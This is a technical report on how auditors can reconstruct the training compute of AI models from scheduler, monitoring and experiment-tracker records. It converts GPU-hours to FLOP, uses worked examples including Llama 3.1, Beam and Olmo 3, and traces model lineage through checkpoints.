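The tools that come closest to Slurm's accounting are those that show finance departments which team used which machines. OpenCost, an open-source example, produces a metric called `container_gpu_allocation`, which gives the number of GPUs allocated to a container over the past minute, along with the pod, namespace and node. OpenCost calculates costs from list prices, but an auditor can ignore the prices and add up the GPUs. Its API can group the results by namespace, Job or label.

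OpenCost's totals are approximate because it works from samples. According to its documentation, one-minute sampling gives an error below 0.5% for a pod that runs for a day or more. The result can be 2% too low for a one-hour pod and 20% too low for a five-minute pod. A query with hourly sampling could miss a one-hour pod altogether. The error hardly affects a long training run, but it could matter for a project with thousands of short jobs.

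When an auditor groups workloads by a label, Kubecost, a related commercial tool, lists those without the label under `__unallocated__`. A training job whose owner forgot the label therefore appears there instead of under its project. If a pod and its namespace have different values for the same label, Kubecost uses the pod's.

#### Inventories of AI software

A pod's spec names the container image that holds the training program, often by a tag such as `latest`. Developers can reuse the same tag for new code, so two nodes may run different programs under one name. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) presents a partial remedy, a Google-made tool called k8s-aibom that lists the AI workloads on a cluster with details of their models and images. It covers only the types of workload it recognises, in namespaces that have opted in. Two standard NVIDIA configurations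 include it by default, but both are for inference (running finished models), so an auditor probably won't find it on a training cluster yet.

### One job, six sources

Suppose that the invented developer from the Slurm example trains on Kubernetes with Kueue. Researcher mlee submits a Job named atlas2-main in the namespace lm-core, with 512 pods of eight GPUs each. It runs from 06:00 on 2 March until 12:00 on 3 March, when Kueue evicts it to make room for a more urgent job. It resumes at 02:10 on 4 March and finishes at 14:10. The true total is:

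512 × 8 × (30 + 12) = 172,032 GPU-hours

Kueue evicts a Job by suspending it, and Kubernetes then deletes the Job's running pods. When the Job resumes, Kubernetes creates new pods and resets the Job's start time. The table shows what an auditor would find the next day if the operator had turned on the audit log with the sample policy and installed OpenCost.

| Source | What it contains on 5 March | GPU-hours calculated from it | Default lifetime |
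|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Pod count, GPU request, start and end on 4 March | 49,152 | Until deletion |
| Pods | The 512 pods from 4 March and their nodes | 49,152 | Until deletion of the Job, or earlier on a busy cluster |
| Kueue Workload | Queue, pod count, GPU request, one eviction | 49,152, plus an unknown amount | Until deletion |
| Events | Nothing from this job | None | One hour |
| Audit log | Creation of the Job by mlee; start and end of all 1,024 pods | 172,032 | Depends on the operator; off by default |
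| OpenCost | 4,096 GPUs in each of 2,520 minutes | 172,032 | 15 days in Prometheus |

The OpenCost figure is 4,096 GPUs multiplied by 2,520 minutes and divided by 60. The audit log figure may differ by a few minutes per pod because a pod exists for a short time before its program starts.

An auditor who relied on the Job itself would miss 71% of the GPU-hours. Kubernetes has no equivalent of Slurm's `--duplicates` option. The Workload's eviction count is the only hint in the objects, unless the job has a maximum running time. In that case, Kueue also keeps a total of the time before each eviction, but resets it to zero if it deactivates the job for running too long.

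Suppose now that the auditor comes in June, and the operator keeps finished Jobs for only seven days and never exported any data. Kubernetes deleted the Job, its pods, their printed output and the Workload on 11 March, and Prometheus deleted the readings later that month. Unless the audit log survived, the cluster has no record of 172,032 GPU-hours of work. The auditor would have to turn to database backups, cloud invoices or the developer's other systems.

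### Schedulers that companies build themselves

The largest technology companies often write their own schedulers and connect them to internal billing. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, by Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, is the best-known published account of such a system. It describes Borg, which preceded Kubernetes at Google. In 2015 Borg ran hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. It recorded every job submission, every task event and each task's detailed resource use in a read-only store that Google's staff could search with an SQL-like language. Google used the data to charge teams, investigate failures and plan capacity.

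Such a store would suit an auditor better than anything in standard Kubernetes, since it keeps a history and ordinary users can't edit it. Google also used it to produce a trace of cluster activity for outside researchers, so sharing job records with outsiders is at least feasible. But the paper is more than a decade old and mostly concerns ordinary computing, so it doesn't show how Google records the training of its current AI models.

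In 2024, Meta's engineers presented MAST, the company's scheduler for AI training. Researchers submit a job without choosing a location, and MAST assigns it to data centres in one region. Two jobs from the same project may therefore run in different regions, so an auditor would need the records of the global scheduler or those of every region.

Smaller companies can buy similar features. Domino's *Get the cost allocation over a time window* describes a machine-learning platform that reports GPU-hours with each project's name, owner and billing tag. This is close to what an auditor wants, but it covers only work that goes through Domino's platform. Retention again depends on cost. Union.ai's *Data retention policy*, for a platform that runs chains of data and training jobs, describes shorter retention as a way to save on storage that leaves users unable to inspect old runs.

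### Experiment trackers

Schedulers treat a training program as a black box that occupies GPUs. Researchers need to know what happened inside it, so they add a few lines of code that report to an experiment tracker. Two widely used ones are MLflow, an open-source program that the company Databricks started, and Weights & Biases, a commercial service that the GPU cloud company CoreWeave bought in 2025. Each time training starts, the code opens a "run", which receives an identifier. The run can then collect:

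- the configuration, such as the number of parameters, the batch size and the location of the training data
- metrics over time, such as the model's error and the number of tokens processed
- the version of the code, usually as the identifier of a commit in Git, a system for tracking changes to code
- checkpoints, or the paths where the program saved them

The usual estimate of training compute uses the parameter and token counts, so an auditor can use a tracker to make that estimate from the developer's working data instead of its public statements. The checkpoint path is equally valuable because it connects a run to a file of weights, which no field in Slurm or Kubernetes does.

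How much of this a run contains depends on the researcher. Both trackers can detect the Git commit automatically when the code comes from a Git repository, but the researcher's code usually has to log the token count. Checkpoints of large models are often too big to upload, so the training program saves them to shared storage, and the tracker has the path only if someone logs it. Researchers can also turn tracking off for a run or delete it afterwards.

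Trackers measure GPU time poorly. Weights & Biases monitors GPUs by default and MLflow does if the user enables it, but in a large job researchers commonly let only one of the many processes report, to avoid thousands of copies of the same metrics. The tracker then records only one node's GPUs. For atlas2-main it would show 8 GPUs, and an auditor who multiplied these by 42 hours would get 336 GPU-hours instead of 172,032.

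Running times can also lead to an overestimate. If the training program continues the same run after the eviction, the run lasts from 06:00 on 2 March to 14:10 on 4 March, or just over 56 hours. Multiplying that by 4,096 GPUs gives about 230,000 GPU-hours, which is a third too many because it includes the 14 hours the job spent waiting in the queue.

### Joining tracker and scheduler records

An auditor needs the tracker's records to identify the model, the scheduler's records to measure the machine time, and a way to match the two. The simplest way is for each record to contain the other's identifier. Slurm gives every job its number in an environment variable, `SLURM_JOB_ID`, which the training code can copy into the run's configuration. Kubernetes can pass a pod its own name, UID and labels. The launcher can also write the tracker's run identifier into a Slurm comment or a Kubernetes label.

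With these identifiers, the auditor can start from a checkpoint, find the run that saved it, collect every job record with that run's identifier, and add up the GPU-hours. The identifier also links restarts that engineers submitted as new jobs, if the training program resumed the same run. Developers have their own reasons to set this up, since engineers want to know which machines a run was on when it failed.

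Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match the records by machine and time. A tracker often logs the name of the machine that reported to it. On Slurm this is normally the node's name, which together with the time identifies the job if the job had its nodes to itself. In Kubernetes the logged name usually comes from the pod, and the auditor can trace the pod to its Job if some record of the pod survives. If the machine name doesn't identify the job, the auditor can compare users and start times, but this fails when several similar jobs start together from a shared login.

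Some scheduler jobs will have no matching run in the tracker, and some runs will have no matching job. A job without a run may have crashed before the tracker started, or it may have generated data with code that nobody connected to a tracker. The auditor knows how many GPU-hours the job used but can infer its purpose only from its labels and command. A run without a job is a greater concern for the compute total, because it suggests that the scheduler's record is missing or that the work ran on machines the scheduler didn't manage.

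The table compares the three systems with their usual settings.

| | Slurm | Kubernetes | Experiment trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Login name on every job | Only in the audit log, which is off by default | Usually the tracker account or login name; may be a shared one |
| Project | Account and optional WCKey | Namespace and optional labels | Project or experiment name that the researcher chose |
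| GPU time | Start, end and nodes; GPU count if configured | GPU request and latest running times; full history only from the audit log or add-ons | Unreliable; often covers one node and may include waiting time |
| Checkpoint location | No field; may be in the script or command | No field; may be in the container's command or settings | Yes, if the researcher's code logs it |
| Retention | Indefinite unless the operator sets a limit | One hour for events; until deletion for Jobs; 15 days for readings in Prometheus | Usually until someone deletes the run |

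## From GPU-hours to operations

The Slurm job in the earlier example used 196,608 GPU-hours, but the legal thresholds are in operations. The European Commission's annex gives a formula for converting one to the other:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Multiplying the GPU-hours by 3,600 gives the product of the first two factors. The manufacturer publishes the peak, which is the highest rate at which the chip can do arithmetic. Utilisation is the average share of that peak that the job achieved. The H100, a common Nvidia training chip, has a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 FLOP) per second. If the example job ran on H100s, it could have performed at most 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP. It would have performed 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation and about 1.1 × 10^23 at 15%.

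Job records give the GPU-hours. Combined with an inventory of the machines, they also give the type of chip and therefore its peak throughput. They do not give utilisation, which the training program usually calculates and logs. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026), for example, used training code that logged tokens per second, achieved teraFLOP and utilisation at every step. It also capped each GPU's power at between 200 and 700 watts, using a command inside the job. A low cap slows a chip down, but the scheduler's record of GPUs and hours has no field for the cap.

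### Allocated, busy and productive time

A GPU can sit idle while allocated to a job, run a program that does little arithmetic, or do arithmetic that doesn't contribute to the finished model. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a job on 16 GPUs that hung for about three hours before a watchdog program stopped it. The job saved checkpoints only at the end of each pass through the data, so it also lost about five hours of earlier work. A scheduler would count all eight hours as allocated. The incident wasted about 130 GPU-hours, enough for one and a half passes through the data.

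The "GPU utilisation" reading from Nvidia's standard monitoring command would not reliably reveal such a problem, because it gives the share of time in which the GPU was running any program. GPUs that are waiting for data from other GPUs often run a small communication program, so they can read 100% while doing almost no arithmetic. An auditor who put this reading into the formula could get a total several times too high. Cluster operators also use "utilisation" to mean how full a cluster is. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) uses this meaning when it reports 83% and 85% for two Meta clusters.

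The formula uses model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the arithmetic required to train the model divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at their peak speed in the same time. MFU depends on which peak the developer used. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), H100s averaged 558 teraFLOP per second. That is 56% of the official peak, but 70% of 794.5 teraFLOP per second, which the paper cites as an estimate of the most an H100 can reach in practice. An auditor who multiplied the official peak by 70% would overstate the total by about a quarter. Asking for the achieved FLOP per second per GPU is safer, because that figure does not depend on the choice of peak.

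Hardware monitors measure how busy the arithmetic units are, and their readings include recomputation, in which a program repeats part of a calculation to save memory. The Commission does not count recomputation, which adds about a third to the arithmetic when the program repeats the whole forward calculation.

### The check from parameters and tokens

Outsiders usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. This holds for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter.

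An auditor can check this estimate by dividing it by the number of operations the GPUs could have performed at their peak. If the implied utilisation is 3%, some tokens are probably missing or some of the jobs did something other than training, and if it is 80%, some jobs are probably missing. Multiplying GPU-hours by the logged MFU is a weaker check because developers usually calculate MFU from the same parameter and token counts as the estimate, so understating the tokens would lower both totals.

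The estimate needs correcting for three kinds of training.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so the formula should count only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the AI company Reflection that has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token.

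The formula undercounts operations when contexts are long because it leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with the others in its context (the text it can use). Attention adds as many as 12 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where width is how many numbers represent each token. Skipping comparisons with later tokens halves this. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), training a model with 259 million parameters on 10 billion tokens took 27.9 GPU-hours with contexts of 512 tokens and 83.4 with contexts of 32,768. The uncorrected formula gives the same number of operations for both.

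The Commission accepts the formula for models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the context length. The 259-million-parameter model exceeds that threshold by a factor of almost 100,000, even at the longer context length. The Commission probably meant the model's width, since the scaling-laws paper it cites compares width with context length. Developers can reduce the arithmetic needed for attention by preventing comparisons between unrelated documents. With that restriction, attention made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pre-training.

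In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter because it needs only the forward pass, while training on a token takes about six. An auditor therefore needs separate counts of the tokens generated and the tokens used for training.

### Llama 3.1 405B

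Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a good test because it is dense and the figures needed for the calculation are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its size as 405 billion parameters, and Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. NVIDIA lists the chip's peak as 989 teraFLOP per second for BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta uses to calculate its MFU.

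6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The first total matches Meta's stated training budget. Dividing it by the second total gives an implied utilisation of about 35%, but Meta reports 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training.

Interruptions probably explain part of the gap. Meta counted 466 in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours, and says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPUs ran at 41% for 90% of the time, the average over all their hours would be 37%.

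Attention could explain the rest. In its benchmark of this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the simple formula. Using that count raises the total to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilisation to nearly 38%. The right correction may be closer to 4%, because NVIDIA's count is roughly what attention would require if the model skipped no comparisons.

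Some smaller effects are harder to account for. Meta used about 800 billion tokens to train the model on long contexts, where attention requires more computation. Even if all of those sequences had been at the maximum length, this would add at most 7% to the total. Midday heat slowed the chips by 1–2%. The model card defines training time only as the total GPU time "required for training each model", so the 30.84 million hours may include fine-tuning or failed starts.

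An auditor who had only the GPU-hours and the 41% figure would have calculated 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% above the estimate from parameters and tokens. Both figures are well above the European threshold, so the error would not change whether the model exceeds it.

### Lower utilisation in newer runs

Llama's 35% utilisation would be a poor default for other models. *Apertus* (2025) describes a dense Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in about 6 million GPU-hours. It was trained on Grace-Hopper modules, whose peak throughput is about the same as the H100's, so the implied utilisation is 29%. But the 6 million GPU-hours exclude loading the weights, failures and downtime. The developers estimate that repeating the run, with these overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would lower utilisation to 20%. Job records would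 be closer to the larger number, because a scheduler counts a GPU as allocated while it loads weights.

Software settings can change utilisation during a run. When the same project extended the context of its next 70-billion-parameter model, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one way of dividing the work among the GPUs halved the speed, so the engineers turned it off. The job records would not distinguish hours run with this setting from hours run without it.

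Beam's pre-training used 6,144 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, for 21.9 days. Reflection puts the chip's BF16 peak at 2,250 teraFLOP per second. The model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6,144 × 21.9 × 86,400 × 2,250 × 10^12 = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The implied utilisation is 13%. Reflection's figures give nearly the same result. MFU was 21% in steady running but averaged 18% because the job sped up slowly after each restart. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model, so overall utilisation was about 14% (77% of 18%).

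If an auditor had assumed 40% utilization, they would have estimated Beam's pre-training at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold and three times too high. Using all 501.3 billion parameters in the token formula would have given 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times what the GPUs could have done at their peak. An auditor would catch the second error immediately by comparing the result with the job records.

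Job records would also be more accurate than the run's start and end dates, because the cluster did other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. They would be more accurate than counting whole racks too, because Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares and for less urgent jobs.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is the larger unknown. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks, or 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the pre-training total. For each GPU that trained the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran inference, mainly to generate answers. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to cover these answers, including discarded ones. In that case, pre-training and reinforcement learning together passed 10^25 FLOP if the reinforcement-learning GPUs averaged more than about 12% of their BF16 peak. Reflection's table of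 utilisation figures covers only pre-training and the stage after it, mid-training. An auditor with only GPU-hours could not tell whether the total passed that threshold, though the developer could work it out from its token counts.

### Number formats and mixed chips

The H100's peak doubles to 1,979 teraFLOP per second in FP8, an 8-bit number format. The Commission counts operations the same at any precision, so a run in FP8 can add up to twice as much counted compute per GPU-hour as one in BF16. Job records do not include the format. If a developer reports an MFU of 30% on H100s without naming the format, the achieved rate could be 297 or 594 teraFLOP per second. Many runs mix formats, which is another reason to ask for the achieved rate. Nvidia's specification sheets also list doubled peaks for "sparse" arithmetic, a shortcut that developers rarely use in training, so an auditor should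 use the dense figure.

When a run uses several types of chip, the Commission lets providers average the peaks, weighted by the number of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at a similar utilisation. Converting each job separately avoids that assumption. Suppose H100s account for 80% of a project's GPU-hours and A100s, which peak at 312 teraFLOP per second, account for the other 20%. Treating all the chips as H100s would overstate the total by 16%.

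A mixture of GPU models does not always require separate conversions. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) lists about 9,680 GPU-hours on A800s and 667 on A100s. The A800 is an export version of the A100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak throughput, so one conversion rate would be accurate for both. The paper reports its FLOP estimates separately and describes the GPU-hours as "hardware occupancy".

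### Failures and repeated steps

After a failure, a job repeats the steps since its last checkpoint. Kokolis and colleagues measured how often this happens on two Meta research clusters that use Slurm, with data covering 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million A100-hours. On the larger cluster, hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time, though checkpoints preserved most of their work.

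Jobs with 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs with 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. The projected average for 16,384 GPUs was 1.8 hours. With hourly checkpoints, a failure loses half an hour of work on average. That would be about 6% of running time on 1,024 GPUs and 28% on 16,384, so the largest runs need to save more often, as Meta says it did for Llama 3.

Runs of more than two days on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs spent about 90% of their time productively, according to Kokolis and colleagues. An auditor should not multiply GPU-hours by this figure, because it counts time in the queue as unproductive and GPU-hours do not include that time. The figure also depends on assumed times for saving checkpoints and restarting, because Meta had no reliable way to track lost work across its clusters. For a particular model, the training log is a better source, since it shows the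 step at which each restart resumed.

Restarts can use more GPU time than the repeated steps account for. Beam's pre-training recovered from 103 interruptions. The first new step typically came 9.7 minutes after the failure, but the job then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching full speed.

The counting rules are unclear on whether steps repeated after a crash belong in the total. Casper and colleagues would count the extra arithmetic, since they include unnecessary work. The Commission counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and steps whose results were lost in the crash arguably did not. The token formula leaves out repeated steps if the developer counts each token only once. The hardware formula includes them if the MFU is an average over every step the job executed.

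### An error budget

The table gives rough error estimates for a pre-training total, based on the runs above. They apply when the job records are complete and the auditor has identified the right jobs. The middle column is for an auditor who also has the training log, with the achieved FLOP per second at each step.

| Source of error | Utilisation known | Utilisation assumed |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | ±2% | ±2% |
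| Peak rate | None, if the log gives FLOP per second | Up to a factor of 2 if the number format is unknown |
| Average rate while training | ±5% | A factor of 2 either way |
| Time lost to failures and restarts | ±5% | Included in the line above |
| Attention and other omissions | ±5% | Included in the line above |
| Combined | About ±9% | A factor of 2, or more in FP8 |

The combined figure of 9% holds if the errors are independent. If they all went in the same direction, they would add up to 17%, still within the Commission's 30% margin. The two worked examples fit this range, since multiplying peak compute by average MFU and the productive share of time gives a total 7% above the token formula for Llama and about 8% above it for Beam.

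An auditor who assumed 27% utilisation could be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction, since the figures range from Beam's 13% to the 56% in *Deep Ignorance*. The Commission's example figure of 50% would be too high for most of these runs. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 A100-hours for a model whose pre-training averaged 21% MFU. Its developers multiplied the measured rate in each phase by the GPU-hours and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the same hours would give 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and put the model over the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23.

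An auditor can settle some cases from GPU-hours without knowing the utilisation. Even at peak throughput, H100s need 2.8 million GPU-hours in BF16, or 1.4 million in FP8, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a model that used fewer cannot have passed it. At the utilisations above, a BF16 run would cross the threshold somewhere between 5 million and 22 million GPU-hours, and in that range an auditor needs the training log.

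## Which jobs belong to a model

To convert GPU-hours to operations, an auditor first needs a list of the jobs that went into the model. On a shared cluster, those jobs are a small part of the records. The auditor could pick them out by their labels, but the people who submitted the jobs chose most of the labels. The auditor can instead trace checkpoint files backwards from the released model, because a training job usually starts from a checkpoint that an earlier job saved and saves another that a later job reads.

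### Lineage as a graph

A model's lineage consists of the jobs, checkpoints and datasets it descends from. It forms a directed graph whose nodes are jobs and files. An arrow runs from each file to every job that read it, and from each job to every file it wrote. If someone overwrites a file, the new version is a separate node.

A job is an ancestor of the released weights if a path of arrows leads from the job to the weights. The training compute in the lineage is then:

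C = sum of FLOP(j) over every ancestor job j

Each job counts once, even if several paths lead from it to the weights.

To tell files apart, auditors can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Copies of a file have the same hash whatever their names, and changing a single bit changes the hash. The search then goes as follows:

1. Calculate the hash of the released weights and look it up in the developer's experiment tracker or checkpoint store.
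2. Identify the job that wrote the file with that hash.
3. List every checkpoint and dataset that this job read.
4. Find the job that wrote each of those files, and repeat step 3 for it. Stop at randomly initialised weights, at data that people wrote or collected, and at files from outside the company.
5. Take each job's GPU-hours from the scheduler, including requeued runs, and convert them to operations.
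6. Go forward from every checkpoint on the list and note any other job that read it.

Without step 6, the auditor would miss abandoned training runs. If engineers trained from a checkpoint for a month, disliked the result and returned to the checkpoint, no path leads from that month's work to the released weights. The auditor can find that work only by checking which other jobs read the checkpoint.

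### A model with six jobs

Suppose the invented developer from the earlier examples trains a much larger model, Atlas 3, on H100s. The table lists six jobs, though in practice each would be a group of scheduler jobs because of restarts. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

| Job | Reads | Writes | GPU-hours (millions) | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
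| Pre-training | Collected text | Base checkpoints | 50 | 7.12 |
| Abandoned branch | A base checkpoint from halfway through | Checkpoints that no job read | 7.5 | 1.07 |
| Synthetic data | Weights of the older Atlas 2 | Dataset | 3.75 | 0.53 |
| Mid-training | Last base checkpoint, synthetic dataset | Checkpoint | 5 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Mid-training checkpoint | Released weights | 10 | 1.42 |
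| Evaluation | Released weights | Test scores | 1.25 | 0.18 |

The auditor uses the hash of the released weights to find the reinforcement-learning job. That job read a checkpoint from mid-training, which is a shorter stage on selected data. Mid-training started from the last pre-training checkpoint, and pre-training began with random weights, so there are no earlier checkpoints to trace. Mid-training also read the synthetic dataset, which the auditor traces to a fourth job. The auditor then searches for other jobs that read these checkpoints and finds the abandoned branch and the evaluation job.

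| Jobs included | GPU-hours (millions) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path (pre-training, mid-training, reinforcement learning) | 65 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| The above and synthetic data | 68.75 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| The above and the abandoned branch | 76.25 | 1.09 × 10^26 |
| All six jobs | 77.5 | 1.10 × 10^26 |

Atlas 3 passes the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York only if the abandoned branch counts. The other five jobs come to 9.97 × 10^25. California's definition mentions neither abandoned work nor synthetic data, so the developer and the auditor could agree on every job record and still disagree about whether the law covers the model.

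The result also depends on utilisation. At 43.3%, the direct path alone would pass the threshold, and below 36% all six jobs together would stay under it.

The first of two complications is how far back to trace a model's ancestors. The synthetic-data job read the weights of Atlas 2, so Atlas 2's own training jobs are technically ancestors of Atlas 3, as are those of any model that generated data for Atlas 2. The counting rule therefore needs a cutoff. As with teacher models, the European Commission would leave out Atlas 2's training, and Casper and colleagues would count it.

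A later job may also use only part of an earlier one. If mid-training had started from a checkpoint 90% of the way through the 50 million GPU-hours of pre-training, the last 5 million would in effect have been a second abandoned branch. The scheduler would show a single pre-training job either way. To divide that job, the auditor needs to know when the training program saved the checkpoint.

### Where the links come from and how they break

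No single system records the whole graph. The scheduler supplies the GPU-hours, but most of the arrows have to come from the experiment tracker, the training program's printed output and its configuration files.

| Link | Best evidence | How it commonly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights to the job that wrote them | Tracker run with the checkpoint's path and hash | Conversion to another file format changes the hash |
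| Job to its starting checkpoint | Training log or configuration file | The configuration only says to load the latest checkpoint |
| Job to its training data | Configuration file and data-loading log | Someone later changes the data under the same path |
| Synthetic dataset to the job that generated it | Generation script and its output log | The script called a model over the network |
| Tracker run to GPU-hours | Scheduler's job identifier in the run | Nobody logged the identifier |

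The first link often fails for innocent reasons. A large training job saves its checkpoint in many pieces, along with the state of the training algorithm. Before release, engineers usually merge the pieces, drop the training state and round the weights to a lower-precision format, so the released file has a different hash from every checkpoint on the cluster. If the developer kept the conversion script and the original checkpoint, the auditor can repeat the conversion, which takes little compute, and compare the hashes.

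Engineers also merge models, so a weights file can have more than one parent. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research lab, did this with the 32-billion-parameter version of its open model Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the two fine-tuning runs that Ai2 merged, which had different learning rates and used about 9,000 GPU-hours each. Averaging two sets of weights takes little computation and could happen outside the scheduler, so the logs might not show the merge. An auditor who found only one parent would miss the other run's GPU-hours.

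Copying or renaming a checkpoint changes its path but not its hash. If one team copies `/ckpt/atlas3/step_90000` to its own directory as `base_v2`, an auditor who has only the paths sees a job that started from an unknown file. An auditor who has hashes for both files can match them immediately, but only if somebody calculated the hashes while the files existed. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB, and the training state takes up several times more, so engineers delete or overwrite most checkpoints. If the logs of both jobs contain a deleted file's hash, the auditor can still link the jobs but can no longer inspect the file.

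When the records are gone but two checkpoints remain, an auditor can compare their weights. Models trained from different random starting points have largely unrelated weights, so a close match is good evidence of common descent, though it doesn't show how many GPU-hours of training separate the two checkpoints.

Reinforcement learning is a less obvious case in which an auditor can miss some of a model's jobs. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs generated answers and continuously sent them to another group, which updated the weights and sent them back. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues report 68,500 GPU-hours for the generator and 27,400 for the trainer. If a developer submits the two as separate jobs, the generator may never save a checkpoint, and an auditor who followed only checkpoints would find the trainer but miss 71% of the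 GPU-hours. An auditor can also miss GPU-hours when a data-generation script sends requests to a model that another team is already running, because those GPU-hours belong to that team's service.

### What whole projects have used

In the Atlas 3 example, the abandoned branch and the evaluation make up 11% of the GPU-hours. Real projects have spent much more on work outside the direct path. The best figures come from studies of energy use and carbon emissions by researchers with access to developers' records.

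#### BLOOM

Over a thousand researchers in the BigScience workshop built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in 2021 and 2022. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that all the experiments project members ran there used 3.46 million GPU-hours, of which the final training run used 1.08 million. Apart from that run, the largest item was an earlier 104-billion-parameter model, which used 23% of the project's energy. Evaluation used under 4%.

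The final run's share of the project depends on the unit. It used 31% of the GPU-hours but 37% of the energy, because about 2.2 million of the project's GPU-hours were on V100s, an older chip that draws less power. A V100 peaks at about 125 teraFLOP per second and an A100 at 312, so at equal utilisation the final run would account for about half of the project's operations. An auditor who took 31% of the project's total FLOP would therefore considerably understate the final run's compute.

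Luccioni and colleagues chose jobs by project membership rather than by tracing files. This is simpler and automatically includes abandoned work, but it misses anything the project did elsewhere. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues make this point about BLOOM in their study of a later model.

#### Moshi

That study, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026), covers Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. Kyutai shared logs of 3,534 training runs and totals for the language model that Moshi builds on. The project used 3.26 million H100 GPU-hours, and the final runs took less than 4% of them. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and ablations (runs that remove one feature to measure its effect) and safety analyses together took 11%. Kyutai did most of the ablation and safety work after training the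 final model, so that work could not have contributed to the weights.

The low share for the final runs is partly due to Moshi's novelty. For its language model, a more standard design, the final run took 15.5% of the compute. The tally also leaves out some machines that Kyutai rented for three months, because detailed data were lacking.

Excluding the language model, 13% of the runs (about 460) used 89% of the GPU time. An auditor could have covered that share by tracing those runs and ignoring the thousands of small ones.

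#### Olmo 3

Ai2's accounting for Olmo 3 has the most detailed breakdown by training stage. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, and each size comes in an "Instruct" version for following instructions and a "Think" version for reasoning. The table combines some of the stages that Morrison and colleagues list, and "development" in it means tuning, failed runs and experiments with data or methods.

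| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixtures | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred answers | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% |

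Ai2's previous accounting, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), had put development at about half of the total. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each needs its own experiments. They also cite Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, who estimated from financial disclosures that final runs took only 10–23% of research compute at three large AI companies. Olmo 3's 18% is within that range, though Ai2's models are much smaller.

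Including experiments could multiply the compute total for the 32-billion-parameter Think model several times over, a far larger difference than the 9% error an auditor with good training logs should expect. The model's final runs used 1.22 million GPU-hours. Its pre-training covered 6 trillion tokens in 1.05 million GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 31%. At that rate, the final runs come to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and all the work in the table comes to 9.2 × 10^24, close to the European threshold of 10^25. The second figure is probably too high, because experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs.

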